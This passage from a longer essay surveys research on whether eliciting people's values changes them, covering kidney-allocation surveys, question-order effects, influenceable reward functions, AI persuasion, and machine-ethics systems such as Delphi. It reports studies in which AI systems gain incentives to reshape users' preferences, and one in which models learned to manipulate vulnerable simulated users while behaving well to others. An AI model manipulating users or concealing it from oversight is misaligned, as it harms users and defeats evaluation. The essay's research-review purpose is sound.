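Experience also changes people as it informs them. In the same comment, Yudkowsky says that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think taking it was an excellent idea, and that he doesn't see this as a reason to take it. His addicted self would know something about heroin that he doesn't, but the drug would also have changed what that self wants. A year among painters could both inform Lena and change what she wants, though more mildly. If she loves painting afterwards, one observer may conclude that she would have wanted this all along had she known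 what it was like. Another may conclude that the year gave her a new taste, and that a year at a better accounting firm would have given her a different one. Both observers have seen everything she did, but they disagree about which changes count as learning.

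## Does the attempt to learn people's values change them?

Lena's two observers disagreed about whether a year among painters had taught her what she wanted or given her a new taste. Researchers who ask people about their values have a similar problem, because answering the questions could help people discover their values or change them.

Suppose Rosa has never thought about who should receive a donated kidney. A researcher asks her to choose between a father of two who drank heavily and a childless woman who never drank. She chooses the woman on Monday, but on Friday, after 200 similar questions, she chooses the father. The researcher's record would be the same under several explanations. Rosa may just have been tired, or she may have cared most about children all along and needed practice to notice it. She may have had no view on Monday and formed one because the researcher kept asking.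 Or the survey may have changed a view she already held, perhaps by mentioning children so often that she came to think they must matter.

Psychologists took more than fifty years to notice this ambiguity in one of their best-known experiments. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people rate household goods, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The ratings of the chosen item rose and those of the rejected item fell, so psychologists concluded that choosing changes what people like. But as Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010, the same pattern would appear even if nobody's tastes changed. Because ratings are rough, someone who gives a toaster and a lamp a 6 each may still like the toaster slightly more. She will then probably choose it and probably rate it higher the second time. When Chen and Risen had people do both ratings before choosing, the ratings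 of the items they later chose and rejected still moved apart.

Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment the same year. They told people that two holiday destinations had flashed on a screen too fast to see, and asked them to pick one. In fact no destinations had appeared, so the picks couldn't reveal an existing preference. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the places they thought they had chosen. So choosing can change what people like, but showing this required an experiment in which chance determined the choice.

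### Who should get the kidney?

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a transplant. Often several sets of trades would help the same number of patients, so there has to be a way to choose between them.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested a way of letting the public break ties in kidney exchange. They first asked 100 people to name things that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and things it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, but the instructions had used age as an example, which the researchers acknowledge probably raised its count. Only nine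 people said that a criminal record should count, though the researchers note that 30 might have agreed if asked directly.

Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers gave each patient a score p that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

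P(people choose i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

This is the noise formula from Anna's coffee machine, with p in place of exp(β × R). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the healthy patient 81 percent of the time. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

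In simulations of five years of matching, an algorithm that broke ties by these scores found a match for the top-scoring patients nearly twice as often as for the bottom-scoring ones. The original algorithm had treated them all alike. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. So an observer who only needs to break ties can badly misjudge the strength of people's preferences with little effect on the matches. But the observer still needs the right order, and each participant had judged each pair only once.

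In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions repeatedly. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order on the screen. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In cases where almost everyone agreed, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time. In controversial cases, they departed from it about 10 to 18 percent of the time. Across all the repeated cases, 47 of the 52 people in the second study departed from their usual answer at least once.

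These departures don't look like slips. In the second study, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, but they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, in one case 13.7 seconds against 9.1. The best predictor of a change was how close the two patients were by the person's own apparent standards. This could mean that the person was indifferent, or that they cared a great deal about both patients and couldn't decide.

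Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 75% | 73% |
| The same person in two sessions | 81% | 80% |
| An imaginary person who always follows one fixed rule | 88% | 89% |

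So a model of Rosa's answers on Monday would predict her answers on Friday only about six points better than a model of a stranger's answers would. The last row shows how much of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to just 60 answers. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. I think this conclusion is a little too strong, because the imaginary person never makes a random error. Someone with fixed values who made some random errors would also fall short of 88 percent.

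The usual measure of stability has a related weakness, which is that it ignores the order of a person's answers. It is the share of occasions on which she gave her more frequent answer. If Rosa chooses the woman five times and then the father five times, she scores 50 percent, though she has probably changed her mind. She gets the same score if she alternates between them every day, which probably means she never decided.

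Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which analysed answers from 404 people who had each judged 60 pairs in at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The researchers also estimated how heavily each person relied on each of eight features, such as years on the waiting list, and how this changed.

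The 196 people with the steadiest answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, in which case a researcher who wants their considered views should trust the early sessions. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later sessions are the better guide. Another 153 people gave unsteady answers and kept changing the weight they put on different features. They may have been treating each case afresh, or not thinking very hard. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle these questions, even when researchers collect them over several sessions, because they don't show why a person changed.

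Models trained on the people with the least steady answers and weights made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often than models trained on the steadiest group. In three of four tests, the models of the least steady group also became less accurate as more time passed after training.

These studies show that people's answers change, but they don't show that asking causes the change, because everyone answered a long series of similar questions. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the six repeated cases at the beginning and end of a fortnight, and giving only one group hundreds of other cases in between. If the groups ended up with different views, the extra cases must have had an effect.

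### What people say when asked why

When people's choices don't reveal their reasons, researchers can ask for them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), interviewers asked 20 Americans which features of a patient should count, then had them choose between patients and explain their choices.

Half of them used a feature in a way that a simple weighted sum would miss. For some, it mattered whether a patient had children but not how many. Others cared about time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. A model that gives every year of waiting the same weight would predict that they favour a patient who has waited four years over a patient who has waited one, when they see no difference.

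People also used the same feature for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because he might not look after the new kidney, and others because they held him responsible for his illness. Both groups would pass over a man who still drinks. If he had stopped for good, only the people who blamed him would still have a reason to pass over him, and a model fitted to choices between current drinkers could not predict that difference.

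Some participants were also still forming their views during the interviews. Four of the 20 changed an opinion they had already expressed, and six were unsure of their judgements, some saying that more information about the patients might change them. The interviewers had told everyone at the start that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several people based their five-year threshold on that figure. They presumably already wanted to help those in urgent need, but before the interview they may have had no view about the fifth year of waiting. So Keswani and colleagues recorded a preference that their own briefing had helped to create, though it was a sensible one based on a relevant fact.

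However, the reasons people give don't always reflect what they thought beforehand. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a survey on moral questions, then secretly reversed two of the statements they had answered. When asked to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes before. In a later experiment on political attitudes, some of the resulting change in attitude remained a week later. An interviewer who asks Rosa why she chose the father may learn her reason, or may prompt her to invent one that she then continues to believe.

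### The order of the questions

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. About 37 percent said yes. When the pollsters first asked whether Russia should let American reporters in, 73 percent said the United States should admit communist reporters. Armstrong and Mindermann cite later research on this effect as evidence that "differences as trivial as question ordering" change how people assess their own values.

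The question about American reporters probably reminded people of a principle most of them already held, that rules should apply to both sides. If so, the 73 percent figure reflects their values better than the 37 percent figure does. But some people may just have been embarrassed to contradict themselves in front of an interviewer, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

The order in which people read moral puzzles can change their judgments, even if they think about ethics for a living. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of puzzles in different orders. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two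 acts alike, and order effects were about as large among philosophers as among everyone else. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine that using a harm as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

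Chance decided who saw which order, so the groups can't have differed systematically beforehand. The questions must have formed or changed some of the answers, though nobody can tell whose. The results also suggest that asking people whether they had already made up their minds is a poor safeguard. A better one, in the spirit of Bernheim and Rangel's method, is to vary the order and rely only on the answers that stay the same. Trolley puzzles are strange and far from everyday life, so order may matter less for questions people have acted on for years.

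### When it pays to move the person

Question order changes people's answers by accident, but a machine that learns what someone wants and then acts on it can have an incentive to change what that person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of decisions over time so that the person's reward function can change and the machine's actions can affect how it changes.

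Suppose Petra reads the news on an app that shows her either ordinary reports or angry clips each day. At first, a day of reports is worth 2 to her and a day of clips is worth −5. A single day of clips changes her values, and from then on a day of clips is worth 6 to her and a day of reports is worth 0. The app plans ten days ahead. R₀ is her reward function on the first day, Rₜ is her reward function when day t begins, and R_end is the one she has after the ten days.

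| Whose judgement counts | What the app adds up | Ten days of reports | Ten days of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra as she is each day | Σ Rₜ(what it shows on day t) | 20 | −5 + 9 × 6 = 49 |
| Petra as she was at first | Σ R₀(what it shows on day t) | 20 | 10 × −5 = −50 |
| Petra as she ends up | Σ R_end(what it shows on day t) | 20 | 10 × 6 = 60 |

If the app goes by how she feels each day, it should steer her towards the clips. She dislikes the first day, but by the third the total for clips is 7, against 6 for reports. The app can infer exactly what she wants on each of the ten days and still do something she would have refused at the start.

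Carroll and colleagues argue that each row of this table roughly matches an existing method. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time goes by the user's reactions as they happen. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles going by the final self, because the person judges the answer after it has had its effect. By that standard, the app has an incentive to change Petra even if it plans only one day ahead. A machine that learns someone's preferences once, then acts on them for a long time, goes by the initial self.

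Carroll and colleagues show that serving the initial self can go wrong too. Suppose Petra already loves the clips when the app first learns her preferences, but would have tired of them by herself. The app would then have an incentive to revive her interest whenever it faded. They also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. A machine that served his initial wishes would push him into that life and then keep him there.

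Changing how far ahead the app plans doesn't solve the problem. If it goes by Petra's daily feelings and plans for only two days, it leaves her alone, because the first day of clips would make her feel too bad to be worth it. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that if a changed person yields more reward on average than an unchanged one, a machine that plans far enough ahead will try to change people. But a machine that plans only a short way ahead will show clickbait that pleases people today and loses their trust tomorrow, a loss that longer planning would take into account.

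They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. One is to pick the right reward function in advance, and they include both Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and attempts to correct for people's biases in this category. Somebody has to make that choice, and the poet's case shows that this approach can still drive a person away from the values it favours. The most cautious proposal lets a machine act only if every version of the person it could bring about would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. That protects Petra from the clips, but in several of their examples it prevents the machine from acting at all.

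The mathematics also can't show whether the influence is bad. The numbers could be the same if the clips were unfamiliar music that Petra disliked at first and then loved, and most people wouldn't object to an app that introduced her to jazz. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their example of a man who comes to enjoy conspiracy theories. Whether any standard can separate such cases is a question for later.

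### What counts as overriding a preference?

Armstrong and Mindermann define the bad kind of influence as overriding a person's reward function. They start from a planner and a reward function that together fit the person's behaviour. A machine overrides the reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function. Their examples range from manipulative advertisements to drugs and brain surgery.

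Suppose we accept that Eva wants to be healthy but gives in when she sees cake, and that fruit is worth 1 to her and cake 0. A machine that puts cake on her counter leads her to a result of 0 when she could have had 1, so it overrides what she wants. A record of her choices wouldn't show this, since nobody forced her to eat. But if we had accepted that she wants cake and acts effectively to get it, the same machine would have helped her. The definition therefore works only after someone has decided what she wants and how well she acts on it, which her behaviour alone can't determine.

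The definition also has no neutral starting point, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. If the cake is already on the counter and the machine leaves it there, Eva's regret is just as high as if the machine had put it there, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her. But if a machine secretly gave Eva a drug that made her always reach for the fruit, her regret would be zero, and the drugging wouldn't count as overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann say the definition doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which most people would think the drug had violated. They draw the uncomfortable conclusion that a machine which served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her.

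Petra's case shows another gap in the definition, which keeps her first reward function fixed and treats whatever she does after the machine's influence as a departure from it. Ten days of clips leave her at −50 by that function when she could have had 20, a regret of 70. This seems right for the clips. But ten days of jazz produce the same regret, so the definition doesn't distinguish a change of mind for good reasons from the effect of the clips.

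### Knowing someone's weaknesses

A machine can also profit from people's errors without changing what they want. An observer needs to know how people err in order to infer their values, and the same knowledge tells a machine how to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong built a simple simulation of this, in which a system picks one of 1,000 new videos each day and gets credit only if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five that exploit her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes it is

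exp(−(distance from her preferences)² − (distance from her weaknesses)²)

but only the match with her preferences makes watching worth her time. A system that knew everything about her got her to finish about 77 percent of its videos and left her worse off than if she had done something else, at about −2.4 a day. One that simply chose the video she would like best got her to finish only 46 percent, and left her better off, at about +3.

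Of the systems that tried to get the simulated user to watch more, the one that began by knowing only her preferences harmed her least, but it did more harm as it learned her weaknesses from what she watched. The researchers conclude that it is more dangerous for a machine to know people's irrationalities than their values. The size of the harm depends on numbers they chose, including how much else the user could have done with her time, but the simulation still shows why a better model of human error doesn't necessarily benefit people.

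### How far can systems move people?

This matters because AI systems can change people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Hackenburg also led a 2025 study in *Science* of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. More than a third of the immediate change in people's political attitudes remained a month later, so the change wasn't just politeness towards the chatbot. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

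People who gave money after talking to a machine may have started to care about the cause, may have already cared and needed a reminder, or may have given in to pressure and regretted it. The donation shows that the conversation worked, but not which of these happened.

The systems in these experiments also had to persuade people, whereas the app in Petra's story only had to please her. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied something closer to her case by training language models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, the models could learn to identify them and behave well towards everyone else, which would make the problem hard to detect from average behaviour. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, or harder to read.

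Millions of people who talk to the same system may also influence one another through it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what the users say next. Suppose people rate the importance of family loyalty from 2 to 8 out of 10, with an average of 5. A system learns the average and reflects it in its answers, everyone moves a fifth of the way towards it, and the system learns from them again. After ten rounds, the ratings range only from 4.7 to 5.3. If people take each repetition as fresh evidence, they also become more confident without anyone having discovered anything new about family loyalty.

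Qiu and colleagues found this kind of narrowing in simulations. They also analysed records of real conversations with GPT models and found that the diversity of what users wrote fell suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. The loop could explain this, but so could changes in who used the new versions or what they used them for. What people type to a chatbot is also only weak evidence of what they value.

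A researcher who first measured opinion after the tenth round would find near agreement about family loyalty and might reasonably take it for a widely shared human value. To learn otherwise, he would need a record from before the first round, or a group of people who had never used the system or talked to those who had.

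## Could the attempt to learn human values improve moral understanding?

If trying to learn people's values can change those values, it could also change them for the better. Russell raised this possibility in his essay for Edge. He wrote that the need to align machines with human values "turns moral philosophy into a key industry sector", and he thought the sector's output could teach something to people as well as to robots. He imagined machines that would hold a long conversation with people, and explore their literature and history, before taking any serious action. People might learn something from their own answers in such a conversation.

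The hope is older than his essay. In a 2007 article in *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued that building ethical machines could improve ethical theory, because a programmer can't leave the details vague. A philosopher can write that a doctor should respect a patient's wishes and also protect her from harm, but a programmer has to decide what happens when the patient refuses a treatment that would save her life. The Andersons quoted Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest". In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen similarly argued that designing an artificial moral agent would force people to examine their own moral decisions in unusual detail, including the parts played by emotion and social skill.

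A more recent version of these arguments is that people could learn from the machine itself rather than from the work of building it. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic hopes that if Claude comes to see further in ethics than people do, it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. The company gives no evidence that this has happened.

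To test any of these claims, we need to know what moral understanding is. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that it differs from knowing the right answer. Suppose a friend with good judgement tells you that eating meat is wrong, and you believe her. You may now know that it's wrong, but if you can't say why, you won't be able to work out whether it's also wrong to eat a deer that died in a road accident. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them when the facts change. Most studies of machines and morality instead measure agreement (whether the machine's answers match people's) or satisfaction (whether people like the process or its results), which are easier to measure.

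### A landlady and her records

Marta lets flats. She believes that she chooses tenants by whether they can pay the rent and will look after the place. A program fits a model to 500 of her past choices, and it turns out that a foreign surname counts against an applicant as much as earning €400 a month less. If Russell is right, four things should happen:

1. A standard that Marta applied without noticing becomes explicit.
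2. She sees that it conflicts with her principle that a name shouldn't matter.
3. She changes either the principle or her conduct.
4. The change is better informed than her old habit was.

The €400 figure could be wrong. If applicants with foreign surnames tend to have shorter rental histories, and the program had no data on those histories, it may have attributed the effect of a short history to the surname. Because of Hume's gap, the program also can't determine whether the penalty reflects one of Marta's values or one of her mistakes. But these problems are less harmful for Marta than for Eva's friend, because he had to act on his interpretation, while she only has to think about hers. She can check the rental histories and ask herself whether names matter to her, and even a wrong figure may lead her to consider something she had overlooked.

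People don't always revise when they see a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left 37 percent of their conflicts unresolved, and that study covered only choices about lotteries. There is also some evidence about moral values. In the late 1960s the psychologist Milton Rokeach had students at Michigan State University rank 18 values. He then showed some of them that students there ranked freedom first and equality eleventh on average, and suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Months later, these students ranked equality higher than a control group did, and more of them responded to a letter inviting them to join a civil rights organisation.

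This is close to what Russell's hope requires, since people changed their conduct after seeing their values written down. But Rokeach chose which conflict to point out and told the students what it meant. Someone who sees equality as a threat to freedom could have shown them the same ranking and praised them for it.

Argument can also change conduct. In a 2020 study, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. The receipts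 don't show whether students understood the argument or just felt guilty when buying food, but the discussion evidently affected their purchases as well as their stated views.

Being better informed is the hardest part to establish. Marta might look at the €400, decide that surnames are a useful guide to tenants, and start defending what she used to do by habit. Calling her revision an improvement requires a standard for judging revisions, and most people who write about machines and ethics take theirs from John Rawls.

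### Working from both ends

In his 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", Rawls proposed to look for principles that would reproduce people's moral judgements about particular cases. He counted only confident, stable judgements from people who had nothing to gain from them. These people also had to be reasonably intelligent and well informed, try to allow for their own biases, and be able to imagine how others' interests felt from the inside. Marta's choices of tenant would not have qualified, because her income depends on them.

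In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the goal reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. If a principle leads to an unacceptable answer in some case, we may change the principle or conclude that we were wrong about the case.

*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on the website LessWrong, applies the method to the two trolley puzzles. Suppose you would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man. One principle that fits both judgements is to save the greater number unless this means using somebody as a tool. Then you read that the reluctance to push may be an evolved aversion to violence at close quarters, which seems a poor reason to let four more people die. But the wish to help as many people as possible may also have evolved, because those who helped others got help in return. If an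 evolutionary origin discredits one intuition, it should discredit the other too. So you have to decide which of your own intuitions to keep as values and which to dismiss as biases, just as Eva's friend had to decide about her cake.

Critics have long complained that this procedure only makes prejudices more consistent. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that many of our moral judgements probably come from discarded religions, or from customs that suited societies long gone. Richard Brandt wrote in 1979 that the procedure may only reshuffle moral prejudices, since making beliefs fit together doesn't make them more credible if they had no credibility to begin with. Marta's grandfather, for example, could have held prejudiced beliefs that fitted together perfectly: that foreigners are dirty, that dirty tenants ruin flats, and that a landlord should turn such tenants away.

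Norman Daniels gave the usual reply in 1979. He distinguished a narrow equilibrium, which covers only principles and judgements about cases, from a wide one, in which both must also fit the best available theories of people and society. To reach a wide equilibrium, the grandfather would have had to find out how foreign tenants treated their flats and ask where he had got his opinion of them. This works against prejudices that depend on a false belief. It has much less effect on a man who knows all the facts and cares nothing for strangers, like the ideally coherent Caligula. It also doesn't guarantee agreement. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* accepts that there may be as many equilibria as people, and a reader commented beneath it that a reflective person may never settle into even one.

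Reflective equilibrium therefore filters out certain kinds of error. It suggests that a machine could help most by supplying the facts that a wide equilibrium needs. A program with access to payment records could show Marta whether tenants with foreign surnames had paid later than the rest.

### A value that people can read

People can reflect on the values a system has learned only if those values are in a form they can read. The networks behind modern AI systems contain billions of numbers, and a person who looked through them would learn nothing about her own standards. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that represents values in a readable form. The method first learns from experts' comparisons how well each option serves each of several named values. It then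 estimates from a person's choices how much weight she gives to each value.

Their running example is a choice between two routes for a car journey. Less negative scores are better.

| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total if time counts double | Total if time counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

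A driver who gives time twice as much weight as fuel should take the highway, although the city route is quicker. She should take the city route only if she gives time more than about 2.7 times as much weight as fuel. So if a driver says that the two matter equally to her but takes the city route every morning, her conduct conflicts with her principle under this model. She could change her route, give up the principle, or object that the model leaves something out, such as her fear of fast roads. First she would need to know what one point of time or fuel stands for, because, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn, the weights depend on the units.

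They tested the method on simulated agents, so no one has yet read and reacted to one of these descriptions of themselves. In one test, simulated drivers chose routes through a map of part of Shanghai. The method reproduced their routes almost perfectly but sometimes estimated their values incorrectly. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the estimates averaged 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. A real driver who cared nothing about the environment would have read that it made up 15 percent of her values, and she might have accepted the error because it was flattering.

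In another test, simulated firefighters had to balance professional caution against saving as many people as possible. These goals often conflict, and the estimates of how much weight the firefighters gave each one were nearly exact. As with Anna's burnt coffee, an observer learns most when different explanations predict different choices.

The method also needs somebody to list the relevant values in advance. If nobody had thought to include surnames, the model would not have identified Marta's surname penalty, and might have attributed it partly to reliability and partly to tidiness. If the list includes only respectable values, the method will tend to make people look more respectable than they are.

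### A rule from four cases

The Andersons had already tried to extract a readable principle from moral judgements in the mid-2000s, with a program called MedEthEx. It dealt with a single dilemma. A patient has refused the treatment that a doctor recommends, and the doctor must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons described each case by how far each action satisfied or violated three duties (to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy) on a scale from −2 to +2. They gave the program ethicists' answers to four cases. It found a rule that fitted them all:

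A patient's refusal should be challenged if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do them any harm or deprive them of a great benefit.

So a doctor should accept a patient's refusal of a drug if it comes from a long-held religious belief, even if the patient may die, but challenge it if it comes from a false belief that all medicines kill. The Andersons considered this a small result in ethical theory. The philosopher W. D. Ross had listed such duties in 1930 but gave no rule for when they conflict. The program's rule settles one kind of conflict, and it gives avoiding harm more weight than doing good, as Ross thought it should. The Andersons also saw the result as support for Rawls's method.

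Of the projects described here, this one produced the best candidate for a gain in understanding, because a doctor can read the rule, argue with it and apply it to a new patient. But people had done much of the moral work before the program started, by choosing the duties and deciding how badly each action violated them. A doctor who can tell that a patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous has also already answered the hardest question. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that methods of this kind assume everybody has the same preferences about what to do.

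The Andersons later built a more general system, GenEth, and tested it by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about ethical cases. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88 percent. That is good agreement, but the test didn't measure whether any of the ethicists had learned something from the system's principles.

### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Delphi by training a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, rather than by looking for a principle. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, and the team's online demonstration received more than four million queries. Delphi's answers could be impressively sensitive to detail. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing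 a bear to please a child as wrong.

The public soon found worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers. Within days the institute added a disclaimer. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) gives an example in which killing a tyrant was wrong, but killing a Tyrant, with a capital letter, was okay. It argues that Delphi can't give reasons for its judgements because it has none, only data and statistical calculation.

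Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the project's full account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the recorded judgement 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. The judgements came mostly from educated white Americans working online, so the score measures agreement with them. The score was probably also high partly because most of the questions were easy, since a version trained on one example in a thousand still scored 86.9 percent.

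Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's approach to Rawls's 1951 paper but left out most of his conditions. Rawls wanted confident, disinterested judgements from people who had thought about the matter, whereas Jiang and colleagues wanted a very large number of judgements about simple, familiar situations, partly to minimise the effect of their own moral views on the result.

Pooling judgements causes trouble even when every judge is careful. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that averaging individual moral judgements creates contradictions. A small example shows how:

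| | Animals feel pain as we do | Killing anything that feels such pain is wrong | Killing animals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bea | Yes | No | No |
| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that learned the majority's answers would give a combination of answers that nobody holds and nobody could defend. Anyone who tried to learn ethics from it would be trying to make sense of a contradiction that arose only from counting the answers to each question separately.

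Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi covers only one side of reflective equilibrium, the judgements about particular cases. They also built a hybrid that adds general principles. It breaks a situation such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts, collects Delphi's judgement of each part and the verdicts of ten general moral rules, and then searches for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. This resembles the method Rawls described, but in his method a person discovers that two of her convictions conflict and has to work out which she can give up. In the hybrid, an optimisation program removes the conflict without anyone having to think about it. The system's answers may become more consistent without anyone understanding morality better. The visitors who tried to explain to each other what was wrong with the $15 million answer may have learned more.

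### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute object to averaging for another reason in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They say people's values improve as they live through new situations, and an average gives no special weight to what the most experienced have learned. They wanted a procedure that would find the wisest values in a population without deciding in advance who the wise people are.

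The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. About 97 percent arrived at what the researchers call a values card, a short list of things to attend to. Three people who say they value honesty might end up with different cards, because one pays attention to the strength of the evidence, another to how the listener could misunderstand, and the third to whether the words feel true to say.

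Next, each participant read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in some context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one there, for example because the new value makes clear what was really important about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters. A mother who used to insist that her son obey her might come to think that she really wanted him to take responsibility. The results formed a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links from a less wise value to a wiser one.

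The researchers picked the winners using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, some of A's support passes to D. This resembles asking everybody to recommend the best person they know for a job, then asking the people recommended the same question.

Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even if others had judged another value wiser. These figures measure satisfaction. The figure closest to measuring understanding is the 70.3 percent who said they had learned something about other people's values. But people are poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets,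 after trying to explain how they worked. The 500 Americans were not asked to explain another participant's value, so their reports of learning were not tested in this way.

The judgements of wisdom have a more serious weakness, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. People who agreed that the character had become wiser may have recognised a better value or just enjoyed a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people. To test this, researchers could adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of offering people opposite rules, and give half of the participants stories that move from the supposedly wiser value to the less wise one. If those participants also said the character had become wiser, the links would be very weak evidence that some values are wiser than others.

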